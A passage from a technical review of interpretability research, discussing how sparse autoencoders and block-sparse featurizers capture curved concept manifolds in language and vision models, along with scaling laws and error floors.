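Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which this happens. Suppose a manifold spans k dimensions, some k atoms in the dictionary span the same dimensions, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most λ. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two atoms in the dictionary, measured as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. If

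μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then those k atoms capture the manifold with an error of order λ.

For a two-dimensional concept such as a circle, the overlap must be below 1/3. The cosine of 70.5° is about 1/3, and nearly opposite atoms also count as overlapping, so every pair of atoms must be between about 70° and 110° apart. The condition gets stricter as k grows. For the six dimensions of the character count, the overlap would have to be below 1/11, which puts every pair of atoms within about 5° of a right angle.

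The theorem doesn't describe a trained SAE exactly, because its proof keeps the learned dictionary but replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that repeatedly adds the atom that best matches what is still unexplained. This search can give an atom a negative coefficient, which the latents of a standard SAE can't have.

With non-negative latents, two atoms can't cover a circle centred on the origin, because they reach only the wedge between them, which is less than half the plane. Covering the rest takes at least a third atom, pointing away from that wedge. But among any three atoms in a plane, at least two overlap by 1/2 or more, so a standard SAE that covers the circle breaks the theorem's condition.

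Circular features in real models may be easier to cover. Engels and colleagues found that the circular features they studied also vary in intensity along another direction, so the shape is closer to a cone. Three orthogonal atoms with non-negative latents can cover a cone if its sides are within about 35° of its axis. The atoms have zero overlap, so they satisfy the condition for k = 3.

### Three ways to cover a circle

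Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. A circle of radius 1 centered at the origin can illustrate all three.

In compact capture, a small group of atoms acts as a coordinate system. For example, four atoms can point right, up, left and down. A ReLU encoder can give each atom the positive part of the matching coordinate, so the point at 30° on the unit circle gets the code (0.87, 0.5, 0, 0) and is reconstructed exactly. The formal definition uses two atoms, and this example needs four only because latents can't be negative.

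In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold. Suppose 12 atoms are spaced 30° apart around a circle and the SAE uses one at a time. Reconstruction is worst halfway between two atoms, 15° from each, where the smallest possible squared error is sin²15°, or about 6.7% of the point's squared length. The average error around the circle is about 2.3%. The code looks like a list of places on the circle, and no single atom shows that the places are connected.

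Dilution lies between the two. If four of the same 12 atoms can be active at once, two of them are redundant, because two neighbouring atoms are enough to reconstruct any point between them exactly. As a point moves around the circle, one atom drops out and another joins, so the active groups overlap heavily, but no small group covers the whole circle.

Training can favour many atoms even when a few would reconstruct the circle perfectly. A point halfway between two neighbouring atoms needs latents that add up to 1.41 with the four atoms above, but only 1.04 with 12 atoms used two at a time, so the L1 penalty is lower with 12. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that the loss fell slightly as the SAEs covered the circle with more latents. But when the points also varied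 in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped doing this and the loss levelled off early. The intensity direction that Engels and colleagues describe is this kind of variation, so results from a perfect circle may exaggerate the problem.

### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known manifolds. They made 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every activation was the sum of points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, varying k from 3 to 25, and measured how well a few selected atoms could reproduce each manifold's contribution.

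Capture was best near k = 4 and got worse on either side. With fewer active latents, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with many more, each point activated redundant atoms. Such a low best value is a little odd, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average. At k = 4, each manifold gets only one active atom, too few to reconstruct most of them exactly. The best k for isolating manifolds may therefore differ from the best k for reconstructing activations, and in a real network nobody knows how many manifolds are present.

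For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19, with eight or sixteen times as many atoms as dimensions, and analysed those that explained more than about 85% of the variance. None of the designs achieved compact capture on average. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added atoms well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold spans, the pattern they associate with dilution.

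Individual latents covered parts of a manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives temperature as an example. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", was active at one end of the range, and another, for extreme heat, was active at the other. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. How the latents divided a manifold also depended on the encoder. TopK divided the space around the weekday circle by angle, and ReLU divided it with flat boundaries, as expected from Hindupur and colleagues' argument.

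A dictionary of points, such as SpaDE's, can follow a curve if enough points are placed along it, but SpaDE's difficulty with combined concepts applies to curves as well. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if an activation combines a position on one circle with a position on another, a prototype close to that activation lies on neither circle. Covering 12 positions on each circle separately takes 24 atoms, but covering every combination takes 144 prototypes. In Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance.

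### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many atoms, a researcher can try to find the atoms that belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing atoms' directions, which worked for days of the week and months of the year. But two atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and atoms that act as coordinate axes may be at right angles, so this method is unreliable.

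Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents are active together. They record each latent as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j depend on each other after controlling for all the other latents. This improves on ordinary correlation, which can link two latents merely because both tend to be active alongside a third.

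In compact capture the couplings should be mostly positive, because the atoms are active together. In shattering they should be negative, because when one atom is active the others are not, and in dilution they should be mixed. The method therefore groups latents by the strength of their couplings and ignores the sign. It then checks whether each group's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions, as it should be for a manifold. The signs don't always identify the regime correctly. In the four-atom example above, left and right are never active together, which looks like shattering even though the capture is exact.

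On Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Among five measures of how related two latents are, Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that the other is, separated known manifolds most clearly. That comparison used only three manifolds with three latents each, so it doesn't establish that the Ising model is worth the extra effort.

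An SAE with 32,768 latents has more than 500 million pairs, so the method takes considerable effort. It also depends on the quality of the SAE. Latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups, and the groups are least distinct under dilution, the regime found in Llama. The method also cannot remove a dependence whose common cause, such as the topic of a document, has no latent of its own. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, and Goodfire says it is developing designs for finding manifolds directly. One such option is block-sparse featurizers, which switch on groups of atoms together.

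When the concept is known in advance, a researcher can skip the SAE. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fits a curve or surface using activations labelled with the concept's value. The method searches for functions of the value that a linear probe can predict, such as one that is high for the 1970s and low for other decades, then finds the directions that encode them. Applied to the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, it produced a curve along which the decades were roughly separable. Moving activations along the curve changed the release years the model gave. The method avoids the regrouping problem, but it can't discover a concept nobody has labelled.

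### Whether scattered geometry is a failure

Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs on the grounds that good reconstruction preserves geometry, which is correct but incomplete. They found that different SAEs produced closely matching layouts of a manifold even when their individual atoms differed. With 12 atoms used one at a time, the circle's points stay in order and lose at most 6.7% of their squared length.

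The defence requires the SAE to reconstruct the manifold itself well, which a good overall score doesn't guarantee. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance across all text could still lose much of a concept that appears on one token in ten thousand. Preserving the geometry in the full code also doesn't help someone who inspects or changes one latent at a time. Strengthening the "cold weather" latent pushes the activation along a straight line, which may lead off the temperature curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents is often unreliable. Wurgaft and colleagues' results on straight-line steering make that plausible, but neither group tested whether it explains the failures of SAE steering in general.

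The line-breaking study is the best example of separate features describing a curve well. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million features, ten of which respond to overlapping ranges of the character count. Two or three are active at a time, and together the ten closely reconstruct the curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near each feature. The researchers regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. They can describe the attention head's rotation of the curve just as well in terms of a large set of interactions between individual features.

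The curve is easier to understand than the features because it reduces many interactions to one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues say that a researcher who stops at the features has a true but needlessly complicated account, a problem they call a "complexity tax". However, they needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried to understand the task with probes alone and made little progress, since they didn't know which quantities the model tracked or where it stored them.

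Getting from the features to the curve took a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues initially saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could not clearly tell them apart from the examples that activated them. They worked out what each feature did only after testing them on synthetic text with controlled line widths. They could do this because a character count is easy to compute and vary, and they expect the same approach to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrize.

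## Why the same method does better at some layers and in some training runs

The same SAE design can fit one layer of a network well and another badly. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs at different layers of GPT-2 small, reconstruction error was lowest in the early layers, rose through most of the network, and fell again near the end. Replacing activations with their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more at each later layer, even where reconstruction error had fallen. Latents from early layers were easier to explain as responses to particular token patterns, while latents from later layers better matched concepts the researchers expected to find. Most of the research on why layers differ concerns reconstruction error, because an equation describes how it changes with dictionary size.

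### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues found that for a fixed number k of active latents, the error L of an SAE with n atoms follows

L = A·n^(−α) + B

L is the SAE's error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so L = 0.2 means that the SAE leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, with A setting its size and the exponent α setting how fast it shrinks. B is the error that remains however large n gets. A, α and B all depend on k.

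The published fit, error = A·n^(−α) + B for an SAE with n atoms, comes from a single layer five sixths of the way through models in the GPT-4 series. With k = 50 active latents, A = 1.68, α = 0.181 and B = 0.19. Increasing n from 131,072 to 16.8 million reduces the first term from 0.20 to 0.08 and the total error from 0.39 to 0.27, most of which is the floor, B. Doubling the number of atoms reduces the first term by only 12%, and halving that term takes about 46 times as many atoms. With k = 128, α rises to 0.22, but B falls only to 0.18.

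Gao and colleagues hadn't expected an error floor (B), since unlimited atoms allow perfect reconstruction, but they included one because the fit was much worse without it. They tentatively suggest that some parts of the activations have less structure than others and might even be pure noise. SAEs trained on 768-dimensional random noise had an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. At 0.04, doubling the dictionary reduces the error by less than 3%, so the error would be hard to distinguish from a constant. B may therefore describe error that falls very slowly over the sizes tested, rather than a true limit.

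### Every layer of two models

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same law holds at other layers in *The Geometric Wall*. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google, which includes 844 SAEs covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer they took a large sample of activations and computed four measures of its shape:

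- Intrinsic dimension, estimated from how much further away a point's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest.
- Multi-scale curvature. A flat fit to 200 neighbours of a point misses more of their variance than a flat fit to 30 neighbours if the surface bends, and this measure is the difference.
- Tangent variation, which is how much the best flat fit turns between a point and its neighbours.
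- Heterogeneity, which is how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a small neighbourhood.

These describe all of a layer's activations together, whereas a concept manifold describes one concept.

Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate the floor, B, so the researchers first fitted the law at each layer with B set to zero. This gave each layer an effective exponent, which measures how much a larger dictionary helps. They then fitted a separate linear regression for each model to predict the exponent from the measures of shape.

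Curvature was the best single predictor of a layer's exponent. When the researchers left out one layer at a time and predicted its exponent from curvature alone, R² was 0.98 for the 2B model and 0.87 for the 9B model. With intrinsic dimension held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in curvature was associated with an exponent 0.094 lower in the 2B model and 0.046 lower in the 9B model. For comparison, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 among three layers of the 2B model that the researchers studied more closely, so doubling the dictionary cuts the error by 8% at the layer with the lowest exponent and by 15% at the layer with the highest.

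Leaving out one layer is a weak test, however, because adjacent layers are similar. The correlation between the exponents of neighbouring layers was 0.96 in one model and 0.99 in the other, so the 68 layers amount to far fewer than 68 independent observations. Shape also changes with depth, so a regression on shape might only be tracking depth. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out a quarter of the layers at a time, in one continuous block, and also excluded the layers next to that block from the training data. The table gives R² for a fit to all layers and for the held-out blocks. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

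| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The comparison favours shape, but polynomials are a weak baseline because they tend to predict badly outside the range they were fitted to. A more flexible curve in depth explained 99% of the variation across all layers, and shape could not predict the remaining 1%. So the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

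A regression fitted to curvature in one model also predicted exponents in the other, with an R² of 0.92 from 2B to 9B and 0.97 from 9B to 2B. This is encouraging, but both models belong to the same family, and nobody has repeated the analysis on another family.

### Dimension and curvature

In Gemma, layers with a high intrinsic dimension also tend to be more curved. To separate the two properties, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each began as a flat region of 4 to 16 dimensions. They left 13 of these regions flat and added smooth waves of varying height to the rest. They then trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 atoms on every manifold.

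Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, with an R² of 0.82 on its own, compared with 0.09 for curvature. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained with 4,096 atoms, with an R² of 0.51 against 0.23 for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed the flat regions almost perfectly.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose an SAE covers a curved surface with flat patches, like tiles on a dome. If a patch touches the surface at its centre and extends a distance r, the gap at its edge is about ½κr², where κ is the curvature. The squared error is then proportional to κ²r⁴, so patches half as wide have a sixteenth of the error. But halving the width takes twice as many patches on a curve, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions, which is about a million for d = 20. With n patches,

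squared error ∝ κ²·n^(−4/d)

Doubling the number of patches therefore removes 94% of the error on a curve, 75% on a surface and only 13% in 20 dimensions. Curvature scales the whole error but doesn't change the exponent, which depends on dimension. The model of neural network scaling that Michaud and colleagues adapt to SAEs has a similar form, in which the error on a d-dimensional manifold falls as n^(−c/d) for some constant c.

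The tiles are a simplification, but in a real SAE any k active atoms can reach only a flat region of at most k dimensions. This causes no error if the region has enough dimensions to contain the surface and the directions it bends in. A d-dimensional surface can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 directions beyond its own d, so a 6-dimensional surface needs at most 6 + 21 = 27 active atoms, within the 32 that the artificial experiment allowed. Zaher and colleagues therefore left manifolds of 6 or fewer dimensions out of the regressions above. The Gemma layers where they measured a floor had an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26. Even 15 dimensions could require 135 active atoms, well above the 50 in the main analysis.

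### Whether there is a wall

In the patch calculation, error falls towards zero as n grows, so curvature alone doesn't produce a floor. The conference abstract of *The Geometric Wall* calls the error left by curvature "irreducible", and the paper argues that it would persist even with infinitely many atoms. That seems too strong, because different activations can use different sets of atoms, and with enough atoms each activation has a set that fits it. The paper's conclusion makes a weaker claim, that larger dictionaries reduce the residual only slowly over the sizes anyone can train. The artificial experiment is consistent with this claim, because curvature would also raise the error at 4,096 atoms if it increased A and left B at zero.

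Direct evidence about floors comes from only six layers, three in each model, where Gemma Scope has SAEs of at least three sizes. In both models, the fitted floor was higher at layers with more curvature and a higher dimension. With three layers per model, random ordering would produce this pattern in both models one time in 36, so Zaher and colleagues reasonably call the result suggestive.

The floor also changes how to interpret the main regression. Suppose doubling a dictionary halves the reducible error from 0.2 to 0.1. With no floor, the total error also halves, but with a floor of 0.2 it falls only from 0.4 to 0.3. A fit that assumes no floor (B = 0) would therefore give a much smaller exponent. This appears to have happened in the 2B model. When the researchers included a floor in the fits for its three layers, the exponents were all between 0.38 and 0.40. Curvature may therefore predict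 the effective exponent mainly because it predicts the floor.

Undertraining could also produce part of the floor. Google trained the SAEs with a million atoms on 16 billion tokens, but Gao and colleagues' results imply that they needed about 60 billion to converge. If SAEs converge more slowly at some layers, as Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, undertraining would raise the apparent floor more at those layers.

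It is also unclear what the curvature measure detects. Under the linear representation hypothesis, activations form many flat pieces, one for each combination of active concepts, and these pieces meet at angles. A neighbourhood of 200 points could span several pieces and register as curved, even though SAEs are designed for this kind of data. The artificial manifolds were all single smooth surfaces, so they don't test this possibility.

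Michaud and colleagues show that the scaling law can arise without manifolds. Suppose every concept is either present or absent and takes one latent, and the SAE learns the most common concepts first. If the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of latents. A layer with more rare concepts would then have a smaller exponent. Manifolds matter in this model only if covering them more finely reduces the loss more than learning rare concepts does. In one simulation where it did, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other latents went to a single common manifold. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case applies to real networks, and the regressions on Gemma don't include concept frequencies.

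### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the leftover error, or "dark matter", consists of. They fitted a linear map from activations to the SAE's errors on them, and treated whatever the map couldn't predict as nonlinear error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

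The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. But at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active latents. At other layers it fell somewhat, though fewer SAEs were available to check. Larger SAEs also performed worst on the same tokens that smaller ones did.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a sparse-coding search. Total unexplained variance fell by only 3–5% and the nonlinear part barely changed, so the encoder's approximations are probably not the main cause. Adding the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it is not just noise. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and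 its latents were slightly less interpretable. The difference is modest, but its direction is what one would expect if the nonlinear part contained fewer concepts missing from the dictionary.

Curvature could explain these results, because the gap between a curved surface and a flat patch is a nonlinear function of position. Neither study tested this by checking whether the error is concentrated on tokens where the surface bends most. Both studies also rely on Gemma Scope for their results on dictionary size, so they aren't independent.

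### Training choices

Training can also affect how well SAEs work on networks with the same architecture. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes an experiment with 64 small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny) trained to recognise traffic signs under different settings. Of these settings, weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights towards zero during training, mattered most for SAEs. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of latents when weight decay was below about 0.01, and used a diverse set when it was higher. Across the 64 models, SAEs with more specific latents and fewer dead ones (latents that never activate) tended to preserve more of the network's performance in deep layers.

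The change is sharp, but the value 0.01 may be specific to these networks and this narrow task. The effect of weight decay also depends on other settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, so these results don't establish 0.01 as a general threshold.

Other training choices can affect SAEs. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* reports on vision transformers trained with an extra loss term that encourages spatially organised activity. At one setting of this term, SAEs used 11% fewer active latents per input, but the share of dead latents rose 19-fold. The training did not make individual neurons more specific, even though sparsity alone would have suggested that the network had become easier to interpret.

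These results make it harder to compare architectures. If an SAE works better on a transformer than on a recurrent model, the cause could be different weight decay or the choice of layer. A fair comparison therefore has to match the training settings and cover many layers of both models.

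## Image models: from single directions to blocks of directions

Standard SAEs work reasonably well on image models. Newer methods, which use groups of directions, therefore have a real baseline to beat.

### What SAEs find in image models

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained SAEs on the image encoders DINOv2, CLIP (which OpenAI trained to match images with captions) and ResNet (a convolutional network). Each SAE took the whole-image embedding as input. They then trained one linear classifier on the SAE's latents and another on the original embedding, using ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on four test sets with the same classes but different kinds of picture.

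| Test images | DINOv2 | With SAE | CLIP | With SAE | ResNet | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

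The SAE improved DINOv2's scores on four of the five sets but lowered its score on artworks by almost nine points. It lowered ResNet's scores on all five. Olson and colleagues suspect this is because ResNet was trained only on ImageNet, but ResNet also differs from DINOv2 in architecture, and the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. SAEs without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original embeddings, so the gains don't come merely from giving the classifier more inputs.

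Some latents also matched broader categories. For each latent, Olson and colleagues found the smallest category in WordNet, a dictionary organised as a tree, that contains every class the latent responds to. They calculated the share of the category's classes that the latent covers. Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 latents, about 0.1% of the total, covered more than 99% of their category. Six of an equal number of random directions did so, and none of the model's own neurons did. A latent that responds to a single class gets a perfect score automatically, but one late layer had 90 latents that exactly covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

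SAEs trained on image patches find other kinds of concept. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 32,000 latents, eight of them active per token, to explain more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations. One of the most important latents for recognising a rabbit was active everywhere in the picture except on the rabbit, and switched off if the rabbit was removed. The 50 latents that mattered most for dividing an image into objects all followed the objects' borders. Latents for judging depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture.

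The evidence on image generation is weaker. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, not on the activations that produce the image. Strengthening single latents added attributes such as sunglasses or an anime style. They used CLIP to score how well the steered pictures matched text. The pictures scored 0.216 against the original prompt and 0.228 against the prompt with the attribute added. The difference was consistent across 100 pairs of prompts and attributes, but unsteered pictures weren't scored against the longer prompt, so the extra word could account for some of the difference. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, was much harder to steer.

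For LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, the evidence is only qualitative. Many of the same latents were active when the model defined a clock and when it described a picture of one. The researchers measured the latents for the picture while the model was writing its description, so similar wording could explain part of the overlap.

### How a block-sparse featurizer works

An SAE may scatter a curved concept over many atoms, which a researcher then has to regroup. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the grouping into the dictionary. Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) has G blocks of b atoms each, and processes an activation x in four steps:

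1. Encode: compute xW + b₀, where W is a learned matrix and b₀ a bias. This gives G × b numbers.
2. Group: split these numbers into G blocks, so that block g has a list z_g of b coordinates.
3. Select: compute each block's norm ‖z_g‖, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Keep all the coordinates of the k blocks with the largest norms and set the rest to zero.
4. Decode: multiply each remaining coordinate by its atom and add up the results.

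If b = 2 and three blocks have coordinates (−3, 4), (3.5, 0) and (1, 2), their norms are 5, 3.5 and about 2.2. With k = 1, the featurizer keeps only the first block.

A ReLU would set the negative coordinate to zero, changing (−3, 4) to (0, 4), which is a different point in the block. Non-negative latents also stop two atoms from covering a circle in a standard SAE, so Fel and colleagues drop the ReLU.

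The design above is the vanilla BSF. The Grassmannian BSF keeps the atoms within each block at right angles and uses the decoder's atoms as its encoder, so its only other learned parameter is a single overall scale. The Group Lasso BSF replaces the fixed k with a learned threshold θ. It multiplies each block z_g by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), and its training loss penalises the sum of the block norms. With θ = 1, the block (−3, 4) shrinks to (−2.4, 3.2), which keeps its direction but reduces its norm from 5 to 4, and any block with a norm below 1 becomes zero.

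Statisticians had long used penalties on groups of variables. Fel and colleagues also derive the block penalty from a probabilistic model of activations.

### Reading a block

A block's norm indicates how strongly a concept is present, as an SAE latent does, and its coordinates indicate which version of the concept is present. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a colour circle, which can switch on as one unit while the coordinates specify the colour.

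A block's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating its axes changes the coordinates but not the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore collect a block's contributions over many inputs and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. They display the first three as red, green and blue. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a block for arches in DINOv3, a later model from Meta. In both viaducts and churches, patches at the foot of an arch appear red and patches at the top appear green.

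The norm reliably indicates that a concept is present only if the concept's activations are far from zero. If they fill a disc centred on zero, an activation near the centre has a tiny norm even though the concept is present, and the selection step may discard it.

### A test with known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks recover the right units by building artificial activations from 128 known factors. Half were straight segments, and the rest were curves and surfaces such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four factors, without noise. The factors would need nearly 240 dimensions to avoid overlapping, but the activations had only 128, so the factors were in superposition.

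For each factor, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence, then measured how much of the variance in the factor's contribution that block reconstructed. A standard SAE has no blocks, so they used as many of its best-fitting atoms as the factor has dimensions. A method given the true subspaces would score about 0.99.

| Method | Average R² per factor | R² after modification |
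|---|---|---|
| The three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 | |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE, which Francel introduced for language models in 2026, also has multi-dimensional units, called experts. It applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, to the activation before computing each expert's coordinates. It then selects experts across a whole batch of inputs. Removing the leaky ReLU and selecting experts separately for each input raised its score to 0.85.

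MFA, or mixture of factor analyzers, has a more basic mismatch with the data. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use it to divide activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. An activation from region c has the form

x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

where μ_c is the centre, the columns of W_c are the directions, and z gives the position within the region. If several regions could explain an activation, MFA averages their reconstructions with weights that add up to one. Those weights express uncertainty about which region is the right one, so they can't represent two concepts that are both present.

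Suppose one factor varies along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical, and an activation combines 2 of the first with 4 of the second, giving (2, 4). The horizontal region reconstructs (2, 0) and the vertical one (0, 4). Averaging the two with equal weights gives (1, 2), and no weights that sum to one give (2, 4). SpaDE's codes also sum to one, so it has the same trouble with combined concepts. Fel and colleagues modified MFA by keeping its directions but fitting several regions jointly and adding their contributions, which recovers (2, 4) here. They describe this as a heuristic because it drops MFA's assumptions about how activations arise.

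The test favours blocks because its data are sums of a few shapes in small linear subspaces, as a BSF assumes. The best vanilla BSF also used k = 4, the true number of active factors, which nobody knows for a real network. A high score shows that a single encoding pass can solve this problem, which wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show whether real activations have this structure.

The SAE baseline is the vanilla BSF with b = 1. Its latents can be negative, which makes it more flexible than a standard TopK SAE, but the test leaves out JumpReLU and other designs. The scoring limits the SAE to one to three atoms per factor, so the 0.53 measures how compactly the SAE represents each factor. An SAE that spreads a sphere over ten atoms would score badly even if the ten together reconstructed it well.

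MFA does much better on the language models it was designed for. Shafran and colleagues trained it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with up to 32,000 regions. In most settings, steering towards a region's centre scored higher than steering with SAE latents, typically about twice as high. With enough regions, common combinations of concepts can have their own region, although the number needed grows quickly. MFA doesn't avoid the regrouping problem either, since a broad concept such as emotion covers several neighbouring regions.

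Gemma's regions tended to centre on particular tokens, while most of Llama's covered broad themes, even with 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may partly explain this, but the models' training also differed.

### Curve detectors as neurons, atoms and one block

Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that several neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, detect curves. Each responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together they span the full circle, but with gaps. These curve detectors are among the best-studied groups of neurons in interpretability. In 2024, Gorton trained SAEs on the same network and found atoms that fill most of the gaps, but each atom still responds to only one range of orientations.

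Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 atoms per block and found a single block that is active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution m(θ) traces a closed loop, which they split into Fourier modes, or waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m₀, p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors in activation space. The mode ω = 1 completes one cycle as the curve rotates through 360°, so it distinguishes all orientations. The mode ω = 2 completes two cycles, so a curve at 30° and its reverse at 210° land on the same point, and ω = 3 repeats every 120°. These three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Some curve-detecting neurons respond alike to a curve and its reverse, possibly because they depend on the second mode.

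Any closed loop can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so the researchers checked whether the higher ones were artefacts. They kept the first mode of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total size, and passed the result through the block. The second and third modes then each carried only 0.04% of the variance. They were also stronger in the network's raw response (26% and 17%) than in the block's reconstruction, so the block did not create them.

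That rules out noise, but the higher modes could simply result from narrow tuning. A neuron that responds only to a narrow range of orientations has a bump-shaped response, which can't be built from one slow wave, so a population of such neurons automatically contains higher modes. The modes and the bumps may be two descriptions of the same activity, like the curve and the ten features in the line-breaking study. Showing that the network computes with the modes would require intervening on them. The block does give a more compact description, and it does so in a convolutional network, so the approach isn't limited to transformers.

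### How many dimensions a visual concept uses

A BSF can also estimate how many dimensions each concept needs, because a block can use some of its coordinates more than others. Fel and colleagues measured this in DINOv3 with the stable rank, the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest direction. A block that varies equally in three directions, for example, has a stable rank of 3. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 atoms. The block sizes that described DINOv3's activations in the fewest bits were similarly small.

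Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models are two- to four-dimensional, and suggest that this is natural for pictures of a three-dimensional world.

But the number depends heavily on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. If 30% of a block's variance lies along one direction and the other 15 directions share the rest equally, its stable rank is only 3.3, while its effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variance, is about 12. Fel and colleagues also report effective ranks, which average roughly 60–66% of the maximum, or about ten dimensions, for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs with 16 atoms per block. Only the Group Lasso BSF, at 17%, has an effective rank near three. A typical block therefore has a few strong directions and often many weaker ones, which could belong to the same concept or to others that share the block.

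Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than SAE latents did. For each class, Fel and colleagues picked the block or latent that detected it best, and the blocks had higher F1 scores at every sparsity level. But they used class labels to choose the best direction within each block, whereas a latent has only one direction, and k active blocks of three atoms contain three times as many active numbers as k latents. The smoothness of the activity maps is harder to attribute to labels, because it is measured without them. With 64 active units, activity maps varied about a fifth as much between neighbouring patches for blocks of four atoms as for blocks of one.

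### Lighting, shadows and pretzels

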